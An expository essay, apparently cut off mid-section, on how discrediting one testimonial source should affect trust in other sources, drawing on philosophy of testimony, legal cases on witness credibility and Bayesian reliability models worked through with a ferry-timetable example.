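# How discrediting one source affects the credibility of other, less reliable sources

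## Testimony, reliability and what it means to discredit a source

In philosophy, testimony means any case of one person telling another that something is so. The definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* includes casual remarks as well as sworn statements. People get most of what they know about history, science, politics and their own neighbours this way. When a source turns out to be less reliable than the hearer thought, she has to revise her opinion of that source. She may also have to revise her opinion of other sources, but it is much less obvious how.

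Suppose a traveller wants to know whether the island ferry runs on Sundays. A clerk in the harbour office tells her that it does, and so does the owner of a café on the quay. She trusts the clerk more, since timetables are the clerk's job, but then she discovers that the clerk has been reading last year's timetable. She should now trust the clerk less. Whether she should also trust the café owner less depends on where he got his information, not on the fact that she trusted him less than the clerk to begin with. If he asked the clerk, his word is now worth very little. If he watches the boat come in every Sunday, the clerk's mistake doesn't affect his testimony, and he may be the best source on the quay. If he had instead told her that there was no Sunday ferry, discovering the clerk's mistake would make him more credible, because she would lose her main reason for doubting him.

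A source, or testifier, is a person, institution, instrument or AI system whose reports someone takes as evidence for what is reported. Its reliability is how closely those reports match the truth on a given kind of question, since hardly anyone is reliable about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends who are reliable about their own taste in music but less reliable about politics.

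Reliability requires both competence, the ability to get the answer right, and honesty, which means reporting what one believes is right. The clerk with the old timetable is honest but incompetent about Sunday sailings. A clerk who knew the ferry had stopped running but said otherwise to sell a ticket would be competent but dishonest. The reliability of an instrument depends only on competence. The philosopher Paul Faulkner thinks we should therefore hold testimony to a higher standard than eyesight, since a speaker, unlike a landscape, can lie. The usual reply is that people can also deceive us through what we see, for example by selling fakes.

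A discrediting finding is evidence that a source is less reliable than the hearer believed, not necessarily that it is worthless. If she thought a clerk was right 99 times in 100 and learns that he is right only 90 times, he has been discredited, but he may still be more reliable than anyone else she could ask.

### What trust rests on

Whether discrediting the clerk also undermines the café owner's credibility depends partly on why the traveller trusted the café owner. Philosophers disagree about what justifies such trust. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that hearers need positive reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if (a) she has positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and (b) she has no undefeated defeater, meaning no remaining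 reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true. Non-reductionists, whose view goes back to Thomas Reid, accept (b) but reject (a), so they think hearers can trust testimony by default unless they have a reason not to.

Each side has cases that the other finds hard to explain. Reductionists point to the anonymous blogger. Without clause (a), a reader could apparently believe any stranger on any website just because she has no evidence against him. Non-reductionists point to three-year-olds, who learn a lot from their parents without any record of their parents' accuracy to rely on. They also point to the visitor in a foreign country who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel and seems entitled to believe the answer. Some philosophers take a middle position. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, has required positive reasons from adults but not from small children.

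Discrediting the clerk affects the café owner's credibility differently under the two forms of reductionism. Global reductionists ground trust in the general truthfulness of people, so they treat one clerk's mistake as one more observation in a very large sample, and the café owner's credibility drops by an amount too small to notice. Local reductionists want reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. The clerk's mistake removes the traveller's reason to trust the café owner if she relied on the clerk's recommendation, but not if she has checked the café owner's word against the boat many times.

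The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the inference a reductionist hearer makes. One premise is that the speaker, "or people like" the speaker, have generally been reliable in the past. A hearer who knows little about the café owner has to rely on the record of people like him, so it matters a great deal whether the clerk is one of them. Both men work on the quay, so the clerk's mistake counts a little against people who work there, but only the café owner can see the boat.

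A non-reductionist, by contrast, holds that the traveller may trust the café owner by default until she has a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt his word in particular. A fact about the clerk is not a defeater for the café owner unless something connects the two men. But some non-reductionists, including Goldberg and Henderson, add that a hearer must watch for defeaters, and the clerk's outdated timetable gives the traveller a fairly strong reason to ask what the café owner was relying on.

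So both camps should agree that discrediting one source casts doubt on another only if the two are connected in some way. They disagree about a hearer who cannot find out whether such a connection exists. A local reductionist would say that she probably never had enough reason to believe the café owner, while a non-reductionist would allow her to go on believing him. This disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because a hearer who has already ranked two sources usually knows a fair amount about both.

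An old objection to global reductionism suggests how the damage could spread much further. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody can check whether people in general are truthful without relying on what other people say. To check Alice, the hearer asks Bill; to check Bill, she asks Carly; and to check Carly, she asks Alice again. Coady meant this as an argument against global reductionism. But if it also roughly describes how people come to trust their sources, then discovering that Carly is unreliable removes part of the hearer's reason for trusting Bill, and through him Alice, even if the three never spoke about the same thing.

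### Doubting the claim and doubting the source

Defeaters come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim itself is false. If the traveller found a notice from the ferry company cancelling all Sunday sailings, that would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater, a concept from the philosopher John Pollock, is a reason to think that the source's statement is not good evidence for the claim. The old timetable is an undercutting defeater. It means that the clerk's answer is no longer evidence that the ferry runs on Sunday, but it gives her no reason to believe that the ferry has stopped, since this year's timetable may well be the same.

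The company's notice counts against the café owner's claim whatever he based it on, because he made the same claim as the clerk. The old timetable undermines his claim only if he used it or listened to somebody who did. Much careless reasoning about discredited sources comes from treating the second situation as if it were the first.

Undercutting defeaters are closely related to what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of one's evidence. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, give the example of someone who believes that today will be sunny. A sky full of black clouds is first-order evidence against his belief. If he reviews his past forecasts and finds that he has predicted sunshine far too often, that is higher-order evidence. It bears on today's weather only indirectly, through how good he is at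 forecasting.

Higher-order evidence of this sort also applies regardless of what the source claimed. Bad street lighting weakens an eyewitness's testimony equally whether she says the defendant was at the scene or says he wasn't. Discrediting a source therefore does not normally support the opposite of what the source said.

Not everyone accepts that higher-order evidence can defeat a belief. Level-splitters think that the two levels of evidence are subject to separate standards, and steadfasters think that a belief which the first-order evidence really supports can survive any amount of doubt about the believer. De Benedetto and Peruzzi reply that courts routinely defeat testimony this way, but concede that this won't persuade a committed sceptic. The dispute probably matters most when someone has to doubt her own reasoning, such as a pilot short of oxygen who has just worked out that she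 has enough fuel. A hearer judging somebody else is in a simpler position, because her evidence is that the witness said so, and the strength of that evidence always depended on the witness.

### Four findings that all count as discrediting

People call a source "discredited" for quite different reasons, and the reason determines which other sources they should also doubt.

The mildest way to discredit a source is to show that it made a single false report. Honest and competent sources often make them. In *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, an American appeal over an asylum claim, Posner (2007) wrote that "witnesses are prone to fudge, to fumble, to misspeak, to misstate, to exaggerate". Henry Kadia, who said that the government of Cameroon had persecuted him, dated one of his arrests to 28 January 2000 in his written statement but to 8 January at his hearing, more than four years after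 the event. A slip like that is weak evidence about the rest of what Kadia said and no evidence about other asylum seekers from Cameroon.

General incompetence is worse. De Benedetto and Peruzzi describe the trial of members of a motorcycle club for a 1978 killing in a bar in Port Hope, Ontario. David Gillispie testified that he had heard one of the accused say something that pointed to a planned murder. Under cross-examination he admitted that he had been very drunk, and his first statement to the police did not include the incriminating words. His drunkenness casts doubt on everything he reported from that night. It would also cast doubt on the testimony of a friend who had drunk as much, but not on that of a sober barman.

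Dishonesty works differently because it can undermine a source's testimony even on subjects where the source is competent. In the 1995 murder trial of O. J. Simpson, Detective Mark Fuhrman had found a bloody glove on Simpson's estate. He denied under oath ever using a particular racial slur, but the defence had tapes of him using it repeatedly. The tapes showed that he was willing to lie under oath and had a possible motive for doing worse, though they had no bearing on his ability to find a glove. On De Benedetto and Peruzzi's reading, jurors gave these reasons for distrust more weight than the glove. Whether Fuhrman's dishonesty also casts doubt on a second detective depends on whether that detective had the same motive or colluded with him.

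Finally, a source may have had no access to the facts. After the student Luis Andrés Colmenares died in Bogotá in 2010, a witness called Wílmer Ayola gave a detailed account of a group attacking him. The defence produced records showing that Ayola, a security guard, was on duty that night at a building far away. Such records discredit his account even if his eyesight and memory were excellent. They also suggest dishonesty, since it is hard to see how he could innocently have described an attack he was nowhere near. But a source can lack access without being dishonest. The clerk with the old timetable had no access to the current sailings and didn't know it.

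Finding that a witness could not have observed an event can completely discredit his testimony about that event without affecting his testimony about anything else. Ayola is useless as a witness to the death of Colmenares, but he might be a good witness to whatever happened at the building he was guarding. Other people's claims to have seen the attack should be judged by where those people were.

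### False in one thing, false in everything

In its strict form, the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") requires a court that catches a witness lying about one material fact to reject everything else the witness said. *Notice to Police Constble Khizar Hayat Son of Hadait Ullah* (Khosa, 2019), an order of Pakistan's Supreme Court written by its chief justice, traces the maxim back at least to the English treason trials of the late seventeenth century. By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling juries that they could disbelieve such a witness entirely but did not have to.

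The law on the maxim has never been settled. Justice Story, writing for the US Supreme Court in 1822, thought courts were bound to apply it to deliberate falsehoods. John Henry Wigmore, a leading American authority on evidence, called some versions of it "absolutely false as a maxim of life". Latimer, in *Opinion of the Court*, a decision on a military appeal, quotes both men and takes a middle position, that jurors may draw the inference but need not. Posner calls the doctrine discredited, but six years after him Bea (2013), writing for another federal appeals court in *Li v. Holder*, held that immigration judges may use it. A jury instruction proposed in a New York criminal case, which appears in Just Security's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), would allow jurors to draw the inference, but only from an intentional falsehood about a material fact.

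The maxim has some merit when applied to a single witness, because all of a person's statements come from the same character, and a lie is evidence about that character. Story asked, "What ground of judicial belief can there be left", once a witness has shown himself indifferent to truth and falsehood? He limited the point to matters on which a witness could hardly be mistaken, such as the country of his birth. Posner complained that the immigration judge in Kadia's case had ignored this limit and treated innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations as lies. Even a proven lie only lowers the credibility of a witness's other statements by some degree, since someone who exaggerates his beatings may still have been beaten.

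Khosa's order made the maxim binding in Pakistani criminal cases, partly to deter perjury. In 1951 a Lahore court had refused to reject all the testimony of witnesses who had falsely named two men as taking part in a mass killing. It reasoned that witnesses in the Punjab tended to mix truth with falsehood and that a judge had to separate them. Khosa replied that this gives witnesses a licence to lie, and his order also relies on Islamic injunctions against false testimony. He may be right about the licence to lie. But a rule that deters perjury can be good for courts and still be a poor guide to what is true, which is all that matters to someone who only wants to know whether the ferry is running.

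The maxim doesn't justify disbelieving one witness because another was discredited. It makes sense within one witness because the same person's character bears on all of their testimony, so a hearer needs some other link to extend the doubt to a second witness. The case behind Khosa's order provides an example. Two relatives of a murdered man, his brother Muhammad Boota and his cousin Khizar Hayat, testified that they had seen the shooting in a village in October 2007. Hayat was a police constable, and official records showed him on duty in Lahore, hundreds of miles away. The court then disbelieved Boota as well, because he had said he was at the scene to walk Hayat to the bus stop. The finding that Hayat was in Lahore therefore falsified part of Boota's own story. Boota had also changed his account of where the bullet struck, and the medical evidence contradicted him. If he had given a reason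 for being at the scene that didn't involve Hayat, the duty records would not have undermined that explanation.

### A model of a single source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a very simple probabilistic model of a hearer who is unsure about both a claim and its source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes the model and compares it with a rival.

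Let H be the hypothesis that the ferry runs on Sundays, REL the hypothesis that the clerk is reliable, and REP the event that the clerk says yes. Bovens and Hartmann assume that a reliable source always reports the truth, and that an unreliable source answers at random, saying yes with probability a whether or not H is true. They also assume that H and REL are independent before the report, since the sailing schedule does not depend on whether the clerk is reliable.

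Write h for P(H) and r for P(REL). If the ferry runs, a yes comes from a reliable clerk for certain and from an unreliable one with probability a. If the ferry does not run, a reliable clerk never says yes. Hence:

P(REP given H) = r + (1 − r)a

P(REP given not-H) = (1 − r)a

Weighting these by h and 1 − h and adding them gives the overall probability of a yes:

P(REP) = h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a = hr + (1 − r)a

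Bayes' rule then yields the new belief in the claim:

P(H given REP) = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

For trust in the source, note that a reliable clerk says yes exactly when the ferry runs, so with probability h. Bayes' rule gives:

P(REL given REP) = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose the traveller thinks a Sunday ferry rather unlikely, with h = 0.3, and has no idea about the clerk, with r = 0.5 and a = 0.5. The probability that the clerk says yes is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. If the clerk does say yes, her belief in the ferry rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.75 / 0.40, or about 0.56, and her trust in the clerk falls from 0.5 to 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.

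She could have heard a yes in three ways. The clerk may be reliable and the ferry running (an initial probability of 0.15), or he may be guessing and happen to be right (0.075), or he may be guessing and wrong (0.175). A reliable clerk would not say yes if there were no ferry. The three cases total 0.4. The ferry is running in the first two, which total 0.225, and the clerk is guessing in the last two, which total 0.25, so after a yes it is more likely than not both that the ferry is running and that he was guessing.

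Trust goes up exactly when h is greater than a, that is, when a reliable source was more likely than a guesser to give this answer, so the value of a matters a good deal. If a clerk who doesn't know says yes to nearly everything (a = 0.9), then after hearing a yes the traveller assigns a probability of 0.475 to the claim about the ferry and 0.25 to the clerk being reliable. If clerks who don't know almost always say no (a = 0.1), the probabilities after the same yes are 0.825 for the ferry claim and 0.75 for the clerk's reliability.

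The example also illustrates both kinds of defeater. If she now learns for certain that the clerk was guessing, this purely undercuts his testimony, and her belief in the ferry drops from 0.56 back to 0.3, where it stood before he spoke. If she learns instead that there is no Sunday ferry, her belief drops to zero, and so does her trust in the clerk, because reliable sources never err in this model.

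That last feature is the model's main weakness for studying discrediting. A single false report or self-contradiction permanently discredits a source, however reliable the hearer thought it was beforehand. The model does not distinguish Kadia's muddled date from Gillispie's drunken evening, or separate competence from honesty. Merdes and colleagues defend the model as the least a hearer can assume about an unknown source. It can also represent a partly reliable source as a mixture of a perfectly reliable one and a guesser.

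In the worked example, the clerk's credibility fell from 0.5 to 0.375 before anyone had checked anything, only because the traveller did not expect his answer. Merdes and colleagues call this expectation-based updating. They contrast it with outcome-based updating, where someone compares past reports with what actually happened, as with a pregnancy test. Hearers often have to rely on expectation-based updating. But discrediting a source this way is only as sound as the beliefs the source contradicted, so a hearer who starts out wrong will lose trust in the people who could correct her.

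Erik Olsson's alternative replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a probability distribution over degrees of reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means always right, 0.5 means no better than a coin toss, and 0 means always wrong. If M is the mean of the hearer's distribution, her new belief in the claim is Mh / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]. With h = 0.3 and M = 0.75, this is 0.5625, the same as before. A false report shifts the distribution downwards instead of destroying the source's credibility, which is more realistic.

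Olsson also allows for sources that are systematically wrong, such as a thermometer with the ends of its scale swapped. When M is below 0.5, a yes from the source lowers the hearer's belief in the claim. Discrediting a source can therefore turn its reports into evidence against what they say, rather than just making them uninformative. Two hearers with different starting opinions of a source may then take the same report as evidence in opposite directions, which Merdes and colleagues find troubling.

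### Three ways in which sources depend on each other

Both models, so far, contain one clerk. Bringing in the café owner requires a decision about how the two men's answers hang together. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish three forms that a dependence between sources can take, and use the example of a patient who gets a diagnosis from each of two doctors:

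- Shared evidence: both doctors read the same blood test.
- Conferring: one doctor tells the other what she thinks before he gives his opinion.
- Shared background: the doctors trained in the same way and tend to misjudge the same symptoms.

Pilditch and colleagues stress that all three can produce the same matching reports, and that their effects differ only when something in the situation changes. The patient therefore cannot tell them apart just by noticing that the doctors agree. People also allow for some of them better than others. In the experiments that Pilditch and colleagues cite, lay reasoners failed to see how redundant two reports are when they draw on the same evidence, but seemed to do better with shared backgrounds.

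How much a discrediting finding about one source affects another depends on what connects them. Suppose the laboratory admits that it mixed up the blood sample the first doctor used. If both doctors relied on that sample, both diagnoses lose their support. If the second doctor ran his own test but adjusted his opinion after hearing hers, his diagnosis loses part of its support, depending on how far he deferred to her. If they only went to the same medical school, the mix-up is no reason to doubt him, but evidence that the school taught its students to misread that test would be.

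## Two witnesses, one more reliable than the other

The principle under test is that a hearer who trusts source A more than source B must lower her trust in B if she learns that A is less reliable than she thought. This sounds like common sense. The traveller might think that if even the clerk in the harbour office can be wrong about the Sunday ferry, a café owner certainly can.

That argument depends on the word "even". It is sound if the traveller knows that the café owner could not be more reliable than the clerk, because any limit on the clerk's reliability then also limits the café owner's. It isn't sound if she has only judged the two men separately and rated the clerk higher. The first ranking is fixed, whatever she learns about either man, but the second is an estimated ranking, which new evidence can reverse. People use the same words for both ("I trust him more than her"), which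 is probably why the principle seems more general than it is.

### When B cannot be more reliable than A

A source's accuracy rate is the share of yes-or-no questions it answers correctly. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a rate of 0.5, and a perfect source has a rate of 1. We leave aside, for now, sources that do worse than a coin.

Suppose the traveller knows that B's rate cannot exceed A's, and she learns that A's rate is at most t. Then B's rate is also at most t. This argument requires no probabilities, and it applies to every other source that cannot be more reliable than A.

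What the proof lowers is the ceiling on B's rate. Whether the traveller's best estimate of B also falls depends on what she believed beforehand. Say she knows the order and nothing else, so she treats every permitted pair of rates as equally likely. On a graph with A's rate on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the permitted pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Her estimates are the coordinates of the triangle's centre of mass, which is the average of its corners:

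A's expected rate = (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.833

B's expected rate = (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.667

If she then learns that A's rate is exactly x, B's rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and x, so her new estimate of B is the midpoint, (0.5 + x) / 2. Her estimate of B therefore moves in the same direction as her estimate of A, but by half as much. B's expected rate falls from 0.667 to 0.65 if A's rate is 0.8, and to 0.55 if A's rate is 0.6. It rises to 0.70 if A's rate is 0.9, which is higher than she expected.

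With different starting beliefs, learning that A is less reliable than expected can raise B's credibility, even when A is known to be the more reliable of the two. For example, a harbour master either does all the work himself or spends half his time training his assistant. If he does all the work, he is right 90% of the time and his untrained assistant 50%. If he trains the assistant, he is right 80% of the time and the assistant 70%. The traveller thinks the two possibilities equally likely, so she estimates that the assistant is right 60% of the time. If she then learns that the harbour master is right only 80% of the time, she should trust him less but raise her estimate of the assistant to 70%.

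Whatever the hearer believed at the start, if the finding puts A's rate below her old estimate of B's, she has to lower that estimate, because B's rate cannot be higher than A's. The principle therefore follows from a fixed ranking alone when A's rate falls far enough. For smaller falls, she also has to assume something about how the two rates are related, for example that better harbour masters tend to have better assistants.

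### What could justify a fixed ranking

A track record can't justify a fixed ranking of two witnesses, because it only provides an estimate of how reliable each one is. If the clerk has been right 90 times in 100 and the café owner 70, the clerk is very likely the better source, but not certainly.

A better justification is that B sees only part of what A sees. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, propose a logic of expertise that helps make this precise. They describe each source by the situations it can tell apart. Suppose the ferry might run on both days of the weekend, only on Saturday, only on Sunday, or on neither. Someone who knows the whole timetable can tell all four apart. Someone who knows only the Sunday timetable cannot tell "both days" from "only Sunday", or "only Saturday" from "neither". They say a source has expertise on a claim if it can tell every situation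 where the claim is true from every situation where it is false. So the person who knows only the Sunday timetable has expertise on whether there is a Sunday ferry, but not on whether there is a Saturday one.

Suppose that A can tell apart any two situations that B can tell apart. Then B has no expertise where A lacks it, because if A confuses a situation in which the claim is true with one in which it is false, B must confuse them too. Discovering a gap in A's expertise therefore reveals a gap in B's. Two lookouts in a tower might be like this if A sees the whole bay and B's smaller window shows only part of the same view. If fog prevents A from telling the ferry from a freighter, it also prevents B.

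The ranking is also fixed when a messenger's only information is what the clerk told him. Suppose he passes on the clerk's answer correctly nine times in ten and otherwise reverses it by mistake. If the clerk's accuracy is 0.8, the messenger's is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, where the second term covers the times he accidentally corrects the clerk. If the clerk's accuracy turns out to be 0.6, the messenger's falls to 0.58.

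A lookout with the better view may still be the worse source. Singleton and Booth assume that sources are honest and make false reports only about things beyond their expertise. But if the traveller discovers that A lied about the ferry, that is no evidence about B, who may have seen less but reported it truthfully. A's wider view also sets only an upper limit on his accuracy, so if he is bad at recognising ships, B might do better with the smaller window.

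Sometimes the finding that discredits a source also removes the reason for ranking it first. Suppose the traveller ranked A above B because A had the better view, and then learns that A was asleep. This gives her no reason to conclude that B saw even less. Unlike the fog, A's being asleep removes her reason for the ranking. The clerk's old timetable does the same, because she trusted him most only on the assumption that he had the current one.

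A hearer can allow for this by being slightly unsure of the order. Suppose the traveller is 90 per cent sure that A is at least as reliable as B, and she spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over the pairs of rates in which B is better. Her initial estimate of B is then 0.68 instead of 0.67. The table gives her estimates after she learns A's rate.

| A's rate | B's expected rate if she was certain of the order | B's expected rate if she was 90% sure of it | New probability that the order is right, if she was 90% sure |
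|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |

As A's rate gets worse, the traveller who is 90 per cent sure of the ranking at first lowers her estimate of B's rate, then raises it again. If A's rate is 0.6, she trusts B less than she did before but more than she trusts A. If A is no better than a coin toss, B is almost certainly the better source, and she trusts him more than she did at the start. Her small initial doubt about the ranking makes very little difference if A is slightly worse than expected, but a great deal if A is terrible.

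Separate evidence about B can also force her to reconsider the ranking. Suppose B has been right in 70 out of 100 checks, and A's rate turns out to be 0.6. If the ranking holds, B's rate is at most 0.6 and his record must have been partly luck. A source with a rate of 0.6 would get 70 or more right only about one time in forty. Unless the hearer had an excellent reason for the ranking, she should probably give it up.

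### When the order comes from separate estimates

Now suppose the traveller has assessed the two men separately, by comparing each man's past answers with what the ferry did. She puts the clerk's accuracy rate at 0.9 and the café owner's at 0.7. Then she finds the old timetable and lowers the clerk's rate to 0.5. She has learned nothing about the café owner, so his rate stays at 0.7 and she now considers him the more reliable of the two. The principle is false in this case. Her beliefs about the two rates were independent, meaning that learning one rate would not change her beliefs about the other.

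To obey the principle, the traveller would have to lower her estimate of the café owner's reliability anyway, and if she also wanted to preserve the order, she would have to lower it to 0.5 or less. She would then have to do the same for the guidebook, the fishermen and her cousin on the island, if she had trusted all of them less than the clerk. She would lose every source she had on the ferry because of one expired timetable. The café owner's credibility would also depend on tiny differences in her original estimates. If she had rated him at 0.91, just above the clerk, the principle would not apply to him, but at 0.89 he would lose nearly all his credibility. Nothing about the café owner could justify treating those two cases so differently.

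The effect depends on how the traveller came to rank the two men. Suppose a second traveller starts out thinking that all rates from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely for each man. A friend she trusts completely then tells her that the clerk is at least as reliable as the café owner. Her beliefs now match the triangle of permitted pairs described earlier, so bad news about the clerk lowers her estimate of the café owner. All she knows about the café owner is how he compares with the clerk. The first traveller worked out the comparison from what she knew about each man, so she can discard it when one of her estimates changes.

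Hearers often have no record of the sources' reliability and no friend to ask, and assume that one source is more reliable than the other. Liberatore (2018), in *Belief Integration and Source Reliability Assessment*, gives the example of Wikipedia, which for ten months carried an article about Porchesia, a fictitious Mediterranean island with 300,000 inhabitants. Wikipedia's article on the Mediterranean never mentioned it, but users of unknown reliability had written that article too.

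Liberatore suggests that someone in this position can test an assumed order of reliability against the reports themselves. The person first combines the reports according to that order, keeping as many statements from the most reliable sources as can be true together, then adding whatever is consistent with them from the others. The person then checks how well each source agrees with the result. If a supposedly unreliable source agrees with it better than a supposedly reliable one, the person can rule out the assumed order.

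He illustrates this with a mayor who has to protect some houses from a landslide. Three experts have sent him reports:

- Akai writes that the ground at the foot of the slope is stable.
- Bialetti writes that the ground is not stable, but that the landslide is not large.
- Connors writes that the ground is stable and the landslide is not large.

The mayor does not know whom to trust, so he tosses a coin and decides that Akai and Bialetti are reliable and Connors is not. Akai and Bialetti contradict each other about the ground, so he tosses again. He concludes that the ground is stable, as Akai wrote, and that the landslide is not large, as Bialetti wrote, so he builds a retaining wall. But his two conclusions are exactly what Connors reported, and they contradict half of Bialetti's report. By these conclusions, Connors is more reliable than Bialetti, so the mayor cannot consistently keep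 the order of reliability he assumed.

Believing Bialetti about the ground would not have preserved the mayor's ranking either, because Akai's only statement would then have been false, while Connors would have been right about the size of the landslide. The mayor's two top-ranked experts contradicted each other, so they could not both deserve their places.

Liberatore's test can rule out an order, but it can't establish that its replacement is correct. In his story, the landslide comes a week later, killing two dozen workers and burying twelve houses, so Bialetti's doubts may have been justified. The test does show that someone who has merely assumed an order has no reason to defend it when the reports count against it, and she certainly shouldn't use it to lower her trust in Connors because Akai has made a mistake.

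### When both witnesses answer the same question

In the examples with accuracy rates, the traveller learned how reliable A was in general before either man spoke about this Sunday. Often, though, both witnesses have already spoken about the same thing, and what A said has affected how much she trusts B.

Singleton and Booth give an example from a hospital. Dr A says that a patient has a certain condition, and Dr B says that he does not. We then learn that Dr A had earlier said that another patient did not have the condition, although a reliable blood test shows that she does. This is evidence that Dr A lacks expertise on the condition, so it may be reasonable to believe Dr B about the first patient, even though we have learned nothing new about Dr B's training or record.

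The Bovens–Hartmann model, in which a source either always tells the truth or guesses, can be used to calculate the size of such effects. Let H again be the claim that the ferry runs on Sundays. Suppose the traveller gives H a probability of 0.5 and thinks that a guesser says yes half the time. She gives A a probability of 0.8 of being reliable and B a probability of 0.6; these figures are no longer accuracy rates. She also assumes that each man's reliability is independent of the other's and that neither has heard the other's answer.

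A says yes first. If the ferry runs, he says yes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it does not, he says yes only if he is guessing, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Since the two possibilities were equally likely, her probability that the ferry runs rises to 0.9.

Now B also says yes. If he is reliable, he says yes exactly when the ferry runs, which the traveller now believes with probability 0.9. If he is guessing, he says yes with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule:

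P(B reliable, given that both say yes) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 / 0.74 = 0.73

If B says no instead, a reliable B would do so only if there were no ferry, which now has a probability of 0.1:

P(B reliable, given that A says yes and B says no) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 = 0.23

Then the traveller learns that A was guessing, so his answer is no longer evidence about H. She has to replace the 0.9 and the 0.1 with the original 0.5, and both calculations become the same:

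P(B reliable) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

So discrediting A lowers trust in B from 0.73 to 0.60 if the two men agreed, and raises it from 0.23 to 0.60 if they contradicted each other. In both cases, trust in B returns to what it would have been if A had never spoken. The extra 0.13 when they agreed came from A's corroboration, so it disappears when A is discredited. Her belief in the ferry also falls, from 0.97 to 0.80 if both men said yes, and from 0.69 to 0.20 if A said yes and B said no.

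When the witnesses agreed, discrediting A also lowers B's credibility, but this doesn't support the principle, because B's lower reliability isn't the cause. Discrediting B affects A in the same way, though less strongly. If the traveller learns that B, rather than A, was guessing, her trust in A falls from 0.86 to 0.80 if they agreed and rises from 0.62 to 0.80 if they did not.

Most discrediting findings are less serious than learning that someone was guessing, but some are more serious because they show that a source is wrong more often than right.

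| What the traveller learns about A | Trust in B if they agreed | Trust in B if they contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| A's probability of being reliable was 0.4, not 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| A was guessing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A gives the right answer only one time in five | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The last row goes beyond the Bovens–Hartmann model, which has no systematically wrong sources. Agreeing with such a source is evidence against B, so B's standing continues to fall past 0.60, while contradicting him is evidence in B's favour, so it continues to rise past 0.60.

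It also matters how the traveller discovers that A is unreliable. Suppose she goes to the quay on Sunday and finds no ferry. A was wrong, so her trust in A falls to zero, as does her trust in B if he agreed with A. If B said there was no ferry, her trust in him rises to 0.75, which is higher than 0.60 because he was right.

### Agreement about unlikely claims

B's trust returned to its original value of 0.60 only because the traveller gave a Sunday ferry a probability of 0.5. If she gives it 0.3 and B is the only witness, his yes lowers her trust in him from 0.60 to 0.47, because a reliable source would probably have said no. If A also says yes, her trust in B rises to 0.70. If she then learns that A was guessing, it drops back to 0.47. It ends up below 0.60 because B made an unlikely claim. The finding about A only removed the increase that came from A's agreement.

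McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" credibility that one of them lost by reporting something improbable. She also points out that a report can strongly support a claim even while it lowers the witness's credibility, as the clerk's "yes" did when he was the only source.

Ordinary people seem to reason in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, gave participants a series of reports that all supported the same improbable claim. Their trust in the sources fell after the first report and rose as further sources agreed, the U-shaped pattern the Bovens–Hartmann model predicts. In the ferry example, with three independent and initially equally trusted witnesses, the traveller's trust in the first would fall from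 0.60 to 0.47 after his own report, then rise to 0.65 and 0.72 as the second and third agreed. If the other two turned out to be guessing, it would return to 0.47.

McGrew makes an exception for claims that are improbable only because they are specific. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, the claim that ticket 417 won has a prior probability of one in a thousand, but a witness loses no credibility by making it. The same is true in the model if a guesser picks a ticket at random. A reliable witness and a guesser would each name ticket 417 with probability 0.001, so the report does not help the hearer tell which one B is, and trust in B stays at 0.60.

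But agreement about something so specific is extremely strong evidence. If A, whom the hearer trusts to degree 0.8, has independently named ticket 417 too, her trust in B rises from 0.60 to 0.999, because a guesser would hardly ever have picked the same ticket. If she then learns that A was guessing, her trust in B falls back to 0.60. The more specific the claim two witnesses agree on, the more trust in the second she can lose when she discredits the first.

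At that point, though, the hearer should start to doubt that the witnesses were independent. If A was guessing, the chance of the two men naming the same ticket was one in a thousand. It might be more likely that one of them copied the other. If A copied B, B still deserves a trust of 0.60, but if B copied A, his report is worthless. The model can't be used to decide between these possibilities because it assumes that the witnesses had not conferred.

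### When one of two reports proves false

Two witnesses can also report on different things, so that neither corroborates nor contradicts the other. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used such a case in *Iterated Belief Revision* (2009) to criticise a postulate that the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added to the AGM theory, a standard theory of how rational people revise their beliefs. The postulate requires someone who accepts one piece of information and then another that contradicts it to end up with the beliefs she would have had if she had received only the second.

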